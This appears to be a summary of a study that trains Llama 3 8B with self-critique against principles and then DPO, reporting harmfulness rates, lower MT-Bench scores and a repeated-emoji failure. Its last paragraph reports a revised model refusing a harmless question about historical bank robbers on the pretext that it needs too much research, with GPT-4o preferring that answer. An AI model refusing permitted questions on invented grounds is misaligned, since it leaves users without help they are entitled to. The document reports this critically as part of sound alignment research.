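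Zhang first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to hold a conversation and then gave it questions designed to draw out harmful responses. The model criticised each response using a randomly selected principle and rewrote it using another. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of the rewritten responses. It then answered the questions twice more, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer of each pair. Finally, Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs using DPO.

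Harmful requests succeeded 71% of the time with the conversational model and 42% with the final model. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten, mostly because answers to follow-up questions got worse (5.28 to 4.28). Zhang compared only the first and last models, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the model's own revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

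The final model also sometimes ended a response by repeating a friendly closing line and a smiley over and over. Zhang traced this to the rewritten responses, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model learned to imitate. Zhang takes this as a sign that small models may be unable to improve themselves, but didn't run a larger model on the same uncleaned data. A simple filter might have prevented the problem, and Zhang recommends cleaning the rewritten responses before training.

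Few published tests seem to have a 7B-to-13B model choose between its own responses under a constitution. *PRIMEAPE* suggests that this choice would be difficult, since Llama 3.1 8B usually named a "safer" response even when people saw no difference. Self-revision may make the task harder by making the responses more alike. In Zhang's example, a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history, and neither of the revised model's two responses names any. GPT-4o preferred the response that declined on the grounds that the question would take too much research. That is a poor reason to refuse, but it breaks none of the listed principles on toxicity and bias.
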